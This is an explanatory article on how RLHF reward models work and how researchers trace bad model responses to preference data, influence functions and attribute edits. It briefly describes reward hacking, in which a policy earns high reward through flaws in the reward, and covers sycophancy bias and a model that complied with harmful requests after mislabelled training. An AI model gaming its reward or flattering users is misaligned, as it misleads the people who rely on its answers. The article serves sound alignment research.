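# Explaining reward models, and whether explanations of failures help to fix alignment

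## Reward models and what it means to explain one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers train it on comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, so that it gives higher rewards to the kind of response people choose. They then use these rewards in place of human judgments to train a language model, because the training involves scoring far more responses than anyone could pay people to read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

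Language models trained this way still give some bad answers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding what caused a bad answer and correcting that cause, which it compares to how people deal with bad outcomes in daily life. Whether this works depends on what counts as a cause and which part of training one is trying to explain.

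### One prompt, two responses

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. In one example, a user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In one response (the refusal), the assistant apologises, admits it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other (the confident answer), it fluently explains the Electoral College and refers to an official website, but gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's researchers consider the refusal better because it is at least honest.

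RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text from the internet. Developers first train it further on prompts paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

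The next step is to collect preferences. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a human labeler ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers and showed them four to nine responses at a time, because a single ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Each comparison becomes a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. If a labeler picked the confident answer over the refusal, the pair would record that choice but not whether the labeler liked the detail, trusted the website or didn't know how many electors there are.

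The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Developers adjust it until its numbers predict the labelers' choices as well as possible.

### What the numbers mean

To turn rewards into predicted choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

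P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the confident answer has reward 2 and the refusal has reward 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, that a labeler will pick the confident answer. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeler's choice. If the confident answer has a reward of 2 and the refusal has a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler chooses the confident answer and 1.31 when the labeler chooses the refusal. Training adjusts the gap between the two rewards in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice, so the less expected choice, the refusal, has almost three times the effect (0.73 against 0.27).

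If the two responses had rewards of 12 and 11 instead, the prediction would still be 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if the amount added to every reward depends only on the prompt, neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues use this freedom to shift their rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations average zero, which is purely a convention. The scale of the rewards does matter, though. Doubling them from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted preference to 0.88.

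A reward of 12 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and the preference data don't make a 12 for an essay comparable with a 3 for a poem. The question "Why did this response get a high reward?" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't include another response for comparison. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, avoid this problem by explaining only why one response got a higher reward than another.

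### Training the policy

With the reward model in place, developers return to the fine-tuned language model and train it to earn reward. In this role it is called the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from its starting point)

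The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. A response that has become ten times as probable receives a penalty of 2.3β.

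Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. *Back to Basics* (2024) calls the penalty crucial because the policy's text loses coherence without it. Bai and colleagues, however, set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected they could have done without the penalty.

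Companies rarely go through these stages just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers using RLHF in production keep updating the preference data and the reward models, and Bai and colleagues were already updating theirs roughly weekly. Text generated by one policy can therefore become training data for the next, which makes causes harder to trace.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

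Suppose the finished policy gives a user the confident, wrong answer about elections. Someone who asks why could mean three things:

- Why did the policy write this response?
- Why did the reward model score it above the alternatives?
- Why did people prefer responses like it?

It's tempting to treat the policy's behaviour as a readout of the reward. The mathematics doesn't support that. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the best possible policy under the penalised objective: the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(reward/β). Say the starting model writes the confident answer fifty times as often as the refusal, the refusal has the higher reward by one point, and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies the odds of the refusal by e², about 7.4, and the policy still writes the confident answer nearly seven times as often.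 Here the reward model ranked the pair correctly and the policy gave the bad answer anyway, because the starting model was so inclined to it. Set β to 0.1 and the multiplier is about 22,000, enough for the refusal to win easily. (The formula describes the end point of a perfect optimisation. A run that stops earlier leaves the starting model with more influence.)

Liu and colleagues overlook this gap. They infer that the reward model gave a response a high reward from the fact that the policy wrote it, and conclude that "it suffices to explain why" the reward is high. Shortly afterwards they make the weaker claim that a high reward makes a response more likely. That is true, other things being equal, but the reward is then only one of several contributors, and an investigator would have to check how much it contributed in a given case.

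OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which explaining a reward signal's scores only partly explained the policy's behavior. ChatGPT had begun to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. OpenAI's staff traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score outputs with those words above outputs for the same task without them. This explained the goblins in responses to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. But goblins also appeared in responses to other users, where OpenAI had never applied the Nerdy reward. OpenAI attributes this to a style learned in one condition spreading to others, and says that training later models on outputs containing goblins could reinforce it.

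A reward model can differ just as much from the people whose choices it was trained on. Bai and colleagues report that their preference models (their name for reward models) strongly favoured the confident answer over the refusal. Perhaps the labelers had often chosen full, fluent answers without checking the facts. Or perhaps the fuller answers they chose were usually more accurate, and the network learned to reward fullness, which statisticians would call confounding. Bai and colleagues suggest instead that the confident answer, which researchers wrote by hand, was unlike anything in the training data, which contained only text written by language models. All three explanations fit the same score, but the labelers are at fault only in the first, and only in that case would more careful labeling be the obvious remedy.

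Whichever account is right, a policy trained against such a reward model can raise its score by producing more confident errors. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through flaws in the reward rather than through better responses.

The word "people" in the last of the three questions also needs some care. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Their training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data predicts an average over people who often disagree, and a preference it has learned may have no single reason behind it.

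### Causes and correlates

For all three questions, a cause is something whose change would have changed the outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the but-for test that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have occurred but for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* takes the guiding idea from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a cause makes what happens differ from what would have happened without it.

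The encyclopedia also distinguishes token causation, which concerns single events, from type causation, which concerns general tendencies. For a reward model, "the confident tone is why this answer beat this refusal" is a claim about one event, while "confidence raises reward" is a claim about a tendency, which can hold on average but fail in the case somebody wants to fix.

The but-for test is known to fail when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. Halpern's remedy is to hold some facts at their actual values while imagining the change. If we keep it fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Preference data contain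 many such backup causes. If five hundred pairs all favour a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", deleting any one of them and retraining will barely change the reward, so no single pair passes the test. Deleting all five hundred may change the reward a great deal. The search should therefore look for a set of examples, since testing them one at a time can miss it.

A correlate varies with the outcome but doesn't affect it. For example, a reward model might give 1 to every accurate answer and 0 to every inaccurate one, regardless of length. If it is tested on 100 long answers, of which 80 are accurate, and 100 short ones, of which 30 are accurate, the long answers will average 0.8 and the short ones 0.3. The gap of 0.5 comes entirely from accuracy, so a tester who reported that the reward model favours length would be wrong. Padding a short, accurate answer without changing any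 of its claims would leave its reward at 1.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) make the same point with sentiment in *RATE*. If the negative responses in a test set happen to contain more typos, comparing average rewards for positive and negative responses mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. They instead want to measure the average treatment effect, which is the change in reward when one property of a response changes and everything else stays fixed, averaged over many responses. To estimate it, investigators write counterfactual rewrites, which are copies of a response with one property edited and, as far as possible, nothing else changed.

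OpenAI's goblin comparison falls somewhere in between. It compares outputs for the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. But an output that mentions a goblin may well be more playful in other ways too, and a reward for playfulness would favour it whether or not the word "goblin" affected the score. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the text again would separate the effect of the words from that of the playfulness elsewhere in the text.

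What counts as an explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) includes this in its definition of explanation. An engineer who knows that a reward model favours long answers learns little from hearing that the winning answer was long. She may want to know which preference pairs led the model to favour length.

### Where researchers look for the cause

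Researchers have looked for causes in four places. Some, like Liu and colleagues, search the training examples for the preference pairs that led to a bad response. Others, including Reber and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, study attributes, which are properties of a response that words can describe, such as length, confidence or flattery. A cause may also lie in internal features, which are directions or units in the reward model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) that researchers can interpret. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose correcting some biases by intervening on such features. The fourth place is stated reasons, or rationales, in which a person or a model says why one response is better.

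The first three of these can all be right about the same failure. For example, labelers choose confident answers in many preference pairs, the reward model develops an internal feature that responds to confidence, and a confident tone then raises the reward. The most useful description depends mainly on whether one can change the data, the responses or the network.

A stated reason why a response is better may have played no part in its score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. It gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces one for each decision of another model. These explanations will sound like good human reasons, but nothing ties them to what happened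 inside the model that made the decisions.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example in which a system highlights the input words that supposedly drove a model's decision. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but they learn nothing about how the model decides. People repairing a language model can be misled in the same way. A team might explain a bad answer, retrain the model based on that explanation, and get a better model, even though retraining with other examples would have helped as much.

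Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They doubt anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, since one simpler than the model has to leave something out. For example, the claim that the confident answer about elections scored well because it is accurate is plausible to a reader who doesn't know the number of electors, but it cannot be faithful, since the answer is wrong. The claim that it scored well because it looks thorough is also plausible, and might be true. To find out, someone would have to remove what makes the answer look thorough, without changing its claims, and see whether the score falls.

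## Tracing a bad response to training examples and unlearning them

Liu and colleagues search the preference pairs for the cause of a bad response. In one of their examples, a user has a job interview at a coffee shop and asks what to wear. The shop is relaxed and most customers are students, but the user wants to look professional. The policy suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt. The search found a pair in which someone asked for comfortable, casual trousers for girls, and the preferred response recommended leggings, flared trousers and a cropped jacket. It also found a pair about interviews, in which the preferred response suggested seeing a stylist.

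The label on the trousers pair is reasonable, because leggings are a sensible answer to a question about casual clothes. They become a problem only if the reward model also favours them for interviews. Other labels look mistaken. In one pair, a user asked where to learn about selling on Amazon, and the labeler chose a vague response over one that named the relevant page and forums. Liu and colleagues study failures caused by both kinds of misleading pair, but not failures caused by pairs missing from the training data.

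### From feature differences to a high reward

The last layer of a reward model takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The list is the response's feature vector, written φ, and the weights form a second vector, θ:

reward = θ · φ(prompt, response)

This example uses two features, though real models have thousands. If a response has feature values (2, 2) and the weights are (1, 0.5), its reward is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.

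For a preference pair, the gap between the two rewards equals

θ · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected))

The part in brackets is the pair's feature difference, and the whole product is its margin. The training objective improves whenever one margin grows and the others stay the same. Liu and colleagues infer that after training, the feature differences in the data have high scores under θ. A response whose feature vector resembles those differences should then have a high reward.

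They consider two ways of measuring the resemblance. The simpler one is to find the pairs whose feature differences lie closest to the response's feature vector, but this can mislead if even the closest pair is far away. The other is to write the response's vector as a weighted average of feature differences, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose two pairs have feature differences (3, 1) and (1, 3). The bad response, (2, 2), is their average, with a weight of 0.5 on each. With reward weights of (1, 0.5), the margins are 3.5 and 2.5, and their average is 3, which is also the reward of the bad response. The two values always match because the reward is linear in the features. But (2, 2) is also the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and of countless other combinations, so Liu and colleagues look for a weighted average made from pairs that are as close to the response as possible.

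### How the algorithm selects pairs

All the weighted averages of a set of points form a region called the convex hull. For the two pairs above, it is the line segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3). A response outside the hull has no exact decomposition, so Liu and colleagues first replace its feature vector with the nearest point in the hull, called its projection. They then look for the set of pairs with the smallest total distance to the projection, requiring that some weighted average of the set equal the projection.

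Checking every possible set is hopeless with tens of thousands of pairs, so they build one up step by step:

1. Compute the projection of the bad response.
2. Rank all the training pairs by the distance from their feature difference to the projection.
3. Add the closest remaining pair to the set.
4. Check whether a weighted average of the set equals the projection. If it does, stop and return the set with its weights. Otherwise go back to step 3.

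Their bound on the running time grows with the 4.5th power of the number of pairs. For the 44,800 pairs in their larger dataset, that would be around 10²¹ operations, so the method is practical only because the search tends to stop early.

The projection can lose part of the reward that needs explaining. A response at (3, 3) has a reward of 4.5, but its projection onto the segment is (2, 2), with a reward of 3, so the selected pairs account for only 3 of the 4.5. With thousands of features, a new response may well fall outside the hull. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how far the projection moved the responses.

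The stopping rule can also leave pairs in the set that have zero weight in the final average. If the data contain a third pair at (1.9, 1.9), the algorithm adds it first because it is very close to (2, 2). The algorithm still needs (3, 1) and (1, 3) to reach (2, 2) exactly. Those two pairs end up with weights of 0.5 each, and the third pair's weight is zero. The third pair still stays in the set, and the later unlearning treats all members of the set alike.

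### Why a good match may not be a cause

The method compares the features of a single response with differences between the features of two responses, so its explanation can change even when the reward model's comparisons don't. Suppose someone adds the vector (2, 0) to the features of every response to every prompt. The feature differences stay the same, and every reward rises by 2, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. But the bad response moves from (2, 2) to (4, 2), whose nearest point on the segment is (3, 1), so the first pair now gets all the weight. Adding (0, 2) instead also preserves the comparisons, but it moves the response to (2, 4) and puts all the weight on the second pair.

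OPT and Pythia, two of the model families in the experiments, add a learned vector of this kind to all their features in the final normalisation layer. The vector cancels out of every margin, so training on preference pairs gives no information about what it should be, but it can still affect which pairs are selected. One could avoid this by explaining the features of the bad response minus those of a better response to the same prompt.

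Training pairs can also end up with low margins because they all share one set of weights, even though training raises margins. For example, a reward model might have a single feature, equal to 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. It is trained on 13 preference pairs, each with one confident and one hedged answer, and labelers chose the confident answer in ten of them. The best fit predicts a confident choice with probability 10/13, so the reward for confidence is ln(10/3), or about 1.20. The ten pairs where labelers chose the confident answer have a margin of 1.20, and the other three have a margin of −1.20.

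A mislabelled pair is especially likely to end up like those three if correctly labelled pairs outnumber it. A response that resembled its feature difference would then have a low reward. Liu and colleagues could have checked the margins of the pairs they selected, but they don't report them.

Even a pair with a high margin and a perfect match might have made no difference to the reward, because the decomposition describes only the finished weights. It would also hold for a pair that the reward model had never trained on. Whether a pair helped cause the reward depends on how the weights would have turned out without it.

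### Reversing the training

After finding a set of pairs, Liu and colleagues adjust the existing models in two phases rather than deleting the pairs and retraining everything. They decide against deletion because retraining would take a lot of compute, and because pairs that mislead on one prompt, like the advice on casual trousers, may help on others.

In the first phase, Liu and colleagues change the reward model by running its training in reverse on the selected pairs. This technique, known as negative gradient, moves the weights so that the model assigns lower probability to the labelers' choices. In the two-pair example, one step with a step size of 1 changes the weights from (1, 0.5) to about (0.92, 0.37). The margins fall from 3.5 and 2.5 to 3.13 and 2.03, and the reward of the bad response falls from 3 to 2.58.

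The second phase trains the policy again, to maximise

average unlearned reward on the bad prompts − β × (divergence from the original policy on the other validation prompts)

The penalty applies only to prompts where the original responses were satisfactory, so on the rest the policy can change as much as the reward favours.

Lowering the bad response's reward doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the policy's choice depends on how the response compares with others. Suppose a better answer to the same prompt has features (1, 3.5). Under the original weights its reward is 2.75, so the bad response leads by 0.25. The unlearning step lowers both rewards, but it lowers the better answer's more, to 2.22, so the bad response's lead grows to 0.36.

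Liu and colleagues reason that training built up the reward model by adding gradients, so subtracting gradients removes a pair's contribution. But a pair's gradient changes during training. It is scaled by 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and by only 0.03 once the margin has reached 3.5. Subtracting the trained model's gradient therefore doesn't undo the earlier updates. The process also has no natural end, because each step gets larger as the margin falls, and eventually the reward model prefers the rejected response. The result depends on when one stops, and the paper gives no rule for this.

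They argue that a policy cannot unlearn comparisons directly because it outputs single responses, so they go through the reward model. That claim seems too strong, because direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and one could reverse its gradients in the same way.

### Results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation. For dialogue, they trained the language models OPT-1.3B and Pythia-2.8B on full-hh-rlhf, which has 112,000 training examples and is a reformatted version of Anthropic's comparisons. For summarisation, they trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the TL;DR dataset, which has 92,900 training examples. They used 20% of the training data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They used one of two reinforcement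 learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or ReMax, as the base method.

For each task, the researchers held back 500 prompts for validation and scored the policy's responses with a public reward model, separate from the one under repair. They judged 50 responses by hand to choose a cutoff for bad responses. To help with this, they subtracted the reward of the starting model's response to the same prompt. Between 24% and 29% of the 500 responses fell below the cutoff. The algorithm traced these to between 836 and 1,073 preference pairs, just over 2% of the training data for the reward model under repair. That is six or seven pairs per bad response, or more if some responses shared pairs.

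The table shows the main results, which are win rates on separate test prompts. A policy's win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred its response to that of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | PPO | PPO with unlearning | ReMax | ReMax with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
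| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The gains range from 4 to 13 percentage points. With the public reward models as judges, they range from 6 to 13 points.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the repaired policies with the originals on the validation prompts. It preferred the repaired policy on 73% to 81% of the bad prompts and on 69% to 75% of all 500. Without the divergence penalty, the second phase improved the responses it targeted but made many others worse. GPT-4 then preferred the repaired policy on 84% to 92% of the bad prompts but on only 32% to 46% of all prompts.

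The public reward model that labelled responses as bad was also one of the two judges, so a policy could score well with it by learning its quirks. GPT-4, the other judge, gave verdicts about as favourable, so this circularity probably doesn't account for the whole gain. It also matters that the repair used the public reward model's scores, which the base policies never had access to, even indirectly.

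### What the win rates leave unexplained

Liu and colleagues don't report the repaired policy's win rate on the satisfactory prompts, but their other figures imply it. For OPT-1.3B with PPO, 29.4% of the prompts were bad. The repaired policy won on 79.1% of those and on 70.8% of all prompts, so it must have won on about 67% of the satisfactory ones. The same calculation gives between 67% and 74% in every setting with GPT-4 as the judge.

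In Liu and colleagues' results, the repaired policy did clearly better on the satisfactory prompts, where they had diagnosed no fault and a penalty held the policy close to the original. They nevertheless suggest that their method may slightly degrade responses on these prompts. Perhaps the selected pairs had done widespread damage, and removing their influence helped everywhere. But some more general effect of the extra training would produce the same pattern.

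The paper has none of the controls needed to separate these possibilities. One control would unlearn an equal number of random pairs, and another would unlearn the nearest pairs without the averaging condition. A third would skip the unlearning and run the second phase with the original reward model, to show how much the additional policy training contributes by itself. The only ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method) concerns the divergence penalty.

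The tables also have no error bars. With 121 to 147 bad prompts per setting, sampling alone makes each win rate on them uncertain by about seven points either way. That is too little to cast doubt on a win rate of 76%, but enough to hide a moderate advantage over a control.

The experiments are therefore decent evidence that the whole procedure improves small models. Liu and colleagues also treat the improvement as validating their explanations, but that doesn't follow if other pairs would have worked equally well.

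### Influence functions

An older approach asks directly what would happen to a model if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i, and let f be any quantity that depends on the model's weights, such as the reward gap between two responses. The influence of example i on f is

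−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The rightmost factor, ∇ℓᵢ, is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse converts the example's gradient into a change in the weights, and ∇f converts that into a change in f. The predicted effect of deleting one of n examples is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

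We can test the formula on the 13 pairs of confident and hedged answers, because retraining on them takes one line of arithmetic. The reward for confidence starts at 1.20. If we delete one of the three pairs in which labelers chose the hedged answer, the formula predicts that the reward will rise by 0.33, and retraining gives a rise of 0.41. If we instead delete one of the ten pairs in which they chose the confident answer, the formula predicts a fall of 0.10, and retraining gives a fall of 0.11. The estimates are close but not exact because the formula assumes an infinitesimal change, and deleting a whole example is a larger one.

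For a reward model with fixed features, one can compare this directly with the method of Liu and colleagues. Let g be the feature vector of the bad response minus that of a better one, let Δᵢ be the feature difference of pair i, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice. The influence of the pair on the reward gap is then

(1 − pᵢ) × gᵀ H⁻¹ Δᵢ

Liu and colleagues rank pairs by how close Δᵢ is to the bad response. Influence also depends on this closeness, but the factor 1 − pᵢ reduces the influence of pairs that the model already predicts confidently. At a margin of 3.5, the factor is only 0.03, however close the pair is. The inverse Hessian reduces influence further if many other pairs move the weights in the same direction. Because g is a difference, adding a constant to all the features has no effect.

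### Finding biased labels in preference data

Min and colleagues used influence functions to look for biased labels. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 into a reward model on each dataset and estimated how much each training pair raised the loss on a small validation set. For length bias, the validation set contained pairs in which the better response was shorter.

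A randomly chosen flipped pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. A nearest-neighbour method, which ranked training pairs by their distance from the validation pairs, reached only 58% and 53%. This method measures distance between the activations for both responses, whereas Liu and colleagues' method measures distance between feature differences. Still, the result suggests that examples can be similar to a target without having much effect on it.

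Even so, most of the flagged pairs had their original labels. Average precision was 0.24 for length and 0.12 for sycophancy, three to four times what picking pairs at random would give. This metric is roughly the share of flagged pairs that had flipped labels, averaged over possible cutoffs.

Some of those original labels may also have been wrong. Min and colleagues ran the method on the unaltered data and gave the 100 pairs that looked most harmful for length to four annotators, including two from the research team. The annotators, who did not know the original labels, disagreed with 47 of them, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. For sycophancy, the counts were 55 and 33.

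The choice of validation set affects which training pairs such a search counts as harmful. When Min and colleagues used a set in which the better response was the longer one, the flipped pairs outranked the others only 20% of the time, because the method treated a preference for long answers as helpful. With validation pairs from a different dataset, made from ChatGPT users' conversations, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. Someone therefore has to decide which preferences are good before the search starts, although 50 well-chosen validation pairs were enough.

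Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after flipping the labels of the pairs that looked most harmful. In the length experiment, flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 50% to 64% on pairs where the better response was shorter, and lowered it from 45% to 38% on pairs where it was longer. Overall accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, rose from 47% to 49%, which is no better than chance. Flipping the labels therefore shifted the model towards short answers without making it noticeably better at telling good answers from bad ones. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives a larger improvement, from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 validation pairs.

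The same estimates can also help advise labelers. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave a non-expert labeler the wrong priorities among correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then used influence on an expert's small validation set to revise those priorities. Agreement with the expert started at about 73% and improved by 15.8%. Revisions based on nearest neighbours reduced agreement.

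### Checking the estimates against retraining

Min and colleagues show that their method finds flipped labels, but this doesn't establish that influence functions correctly predict what a reward model would do without a given pair. The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so they use an approximation and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They acknowledge that the error could grow with the size of the model, and that comparing their estimates with exact ones is infeasible.

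The mathematics assumes that training has reached the single best set of weights, which is true with 13 pairs and one feature. Neural networks rarely stop exactly at a minimum and usually have many equally good solutions, in which case the inverse Hessian may not exist. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence estimates for neural networks often match actual retraining poorly, but match the proximal Bregman response function much better. To compute this function, one starts from the trained network and changes how much one example counts, while penalising any movement away from the current weights and outputs. It measures how the existing network would respond to that change, and the result can differ a lot from a network trained without the example.

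*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the original formulation as performing poorly in practice. A local estimate may be what one needs to repair an existing model, but retraining is better evidence that a pair caused a response in the but-for sense.

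In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) ran a test of this kind on reinforcement learning, using a planted cause. He gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model extra reward for answering one nonsense word with another, so he knew which of the responses it wrote during training had caused the habit. Removing those responses and retraining reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect on it. Liu and colleagues had no such control, although Nautiyal's cause was deliberately concentrated and easy to remove.

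Nautiyal then used influence functions and related gradient-based methods to look for the responsible training steps. These methods did more than four times better than chance. But so did ranking steps by gradient size alone, which contains no information about the habit, and in two of the three runs this ranking matched or beat the best targeted method. When he tried to identify individual responses, the results changed from run to run. An attribution score can therefore look informative because it is high for steps where the model learned a lot, regardless of what it learned.

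*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) has the strongest result on ordinary preference data. It studies OLMo 2, an open language model trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Nobody had planted this behaviour. In some of the pairs, which the developers had generated and graded automatically, a harmful answer was marked as better than a refusal.

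To trace it, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the pre-DPO model's activations on responses generated before and after DPO. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction for the change in behaviour. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the behaviour direction. Adding a constant to all activations doesn't affect the ranking, because the constant cancels in both subtractions.

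They then changed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO training from its starting point. Deleting these pairs reduced the harmful responses by about 63%. Changing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient-based ranking or a language model judge worked less well, so the improvement depended on which pairs they chose. Their ranking was also cheaper, at around $30 compared with $320 and $500. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and DPO has no separate reward model to explain. But it shows that investigators can trace an unplanned failure to preference pairs and confirm the connection by retraining.

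### Deleting, relabelling and unlearning

The result also depends on what investigators do with the bad pairs once they have found them. Suppose that in the 13-pair example, five of the ten choices of a confident answer were mistakes. Deleting those five pairs and retraining lowers the reward for confidence from 1.20 to 0.51. Flipping their labels instead lowers it to −0.47, so the reward model prefers hedged answers. Negative-gradient unlearning on the five pairs lowers the reward past both values and would keep lowering it until someone stopped the process.

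Flipping a label is the right correction when the opposite preference is true, as when a harmful answer beat a refusal. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiments, flipping the labels reduced harmful responses by 78%, more than deleting the pairs did. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, report a 37% gain in safety from relabelling harmful examples in a public preference dataset, with no loss of general performance. But flipping the trousers pair would be a mistake, because leggings were a good answer to the question, and deleting it would discard sound advice. The most obvious remedy in that case is to add pairs about interviews, which none of these three operations does.

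All three also rely on the set of bad pairs being small enough to change without harming the rest of the model. But Nautiyal, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy was spread across the preference data, and that filtering it out with a similar activation-based method meant removing a large part of the dataset.

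## The effect of a response's attributes on its reward

If a reward model's tendency comes from thousands of preference pairs, a list of those pairs doesn't explain much. "This reward model gives flattering responses higher rewards" is shorter and easier to test. Anyone who can query the reward model can test it by adding or removing flattery in a response and scoring it again, without access to the training data or the weights.

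Researchers call such an edited response a counterfactual, but they use the word in two ways. Jiang and colleagues look for edits that would reverse a particular preference, while Reber and colleagues estimate how much an attribute changes the reward on average. Suppose the confident answer about elections has a reward of 2 and the refusal has a reward of 1. If adding hedges to the confident answer lowers its reward to 0.5, the refusal now has the higher reward, so the edited answer is a counterfactual in the first sense. If the reward only falls to 1.5, the edited answer isn't a counterfactual in that sense, because its reward is still higher than the refusal's. Someone estimating the average effect would record a drop of 1.5 in the first case or 0.5 in the second, and average it with the changes measured for other responses.

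### Edits that reverse a preference

A reward model prefers whichever of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher reward. An edited version of either response is a counterfactual if it reverses this preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks for advice about a school exam. A vaguer version of the preferred answer got a lower reward but still beat the other answer, whereas a version that encouraged cheating lost. The lack of harmful advice seems to have mattered more than the detail in this comparison.

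They generate the edits by prompting GPT-4o in two steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the prompt, both responses and their rewards. For each of 15 attributes, it lists the words in one response that bear on that attribute.
2. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the response, making it worse in that respect if it is the winner and better if it is the loser. It has to centre the changes on the words from step 1.

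The attributes are appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (to private information), verbosity, and whether the response avoids the question. The researchers compiled the list partly from earlier datasets and partly by asking GPT-4o why one response might have beaten another.

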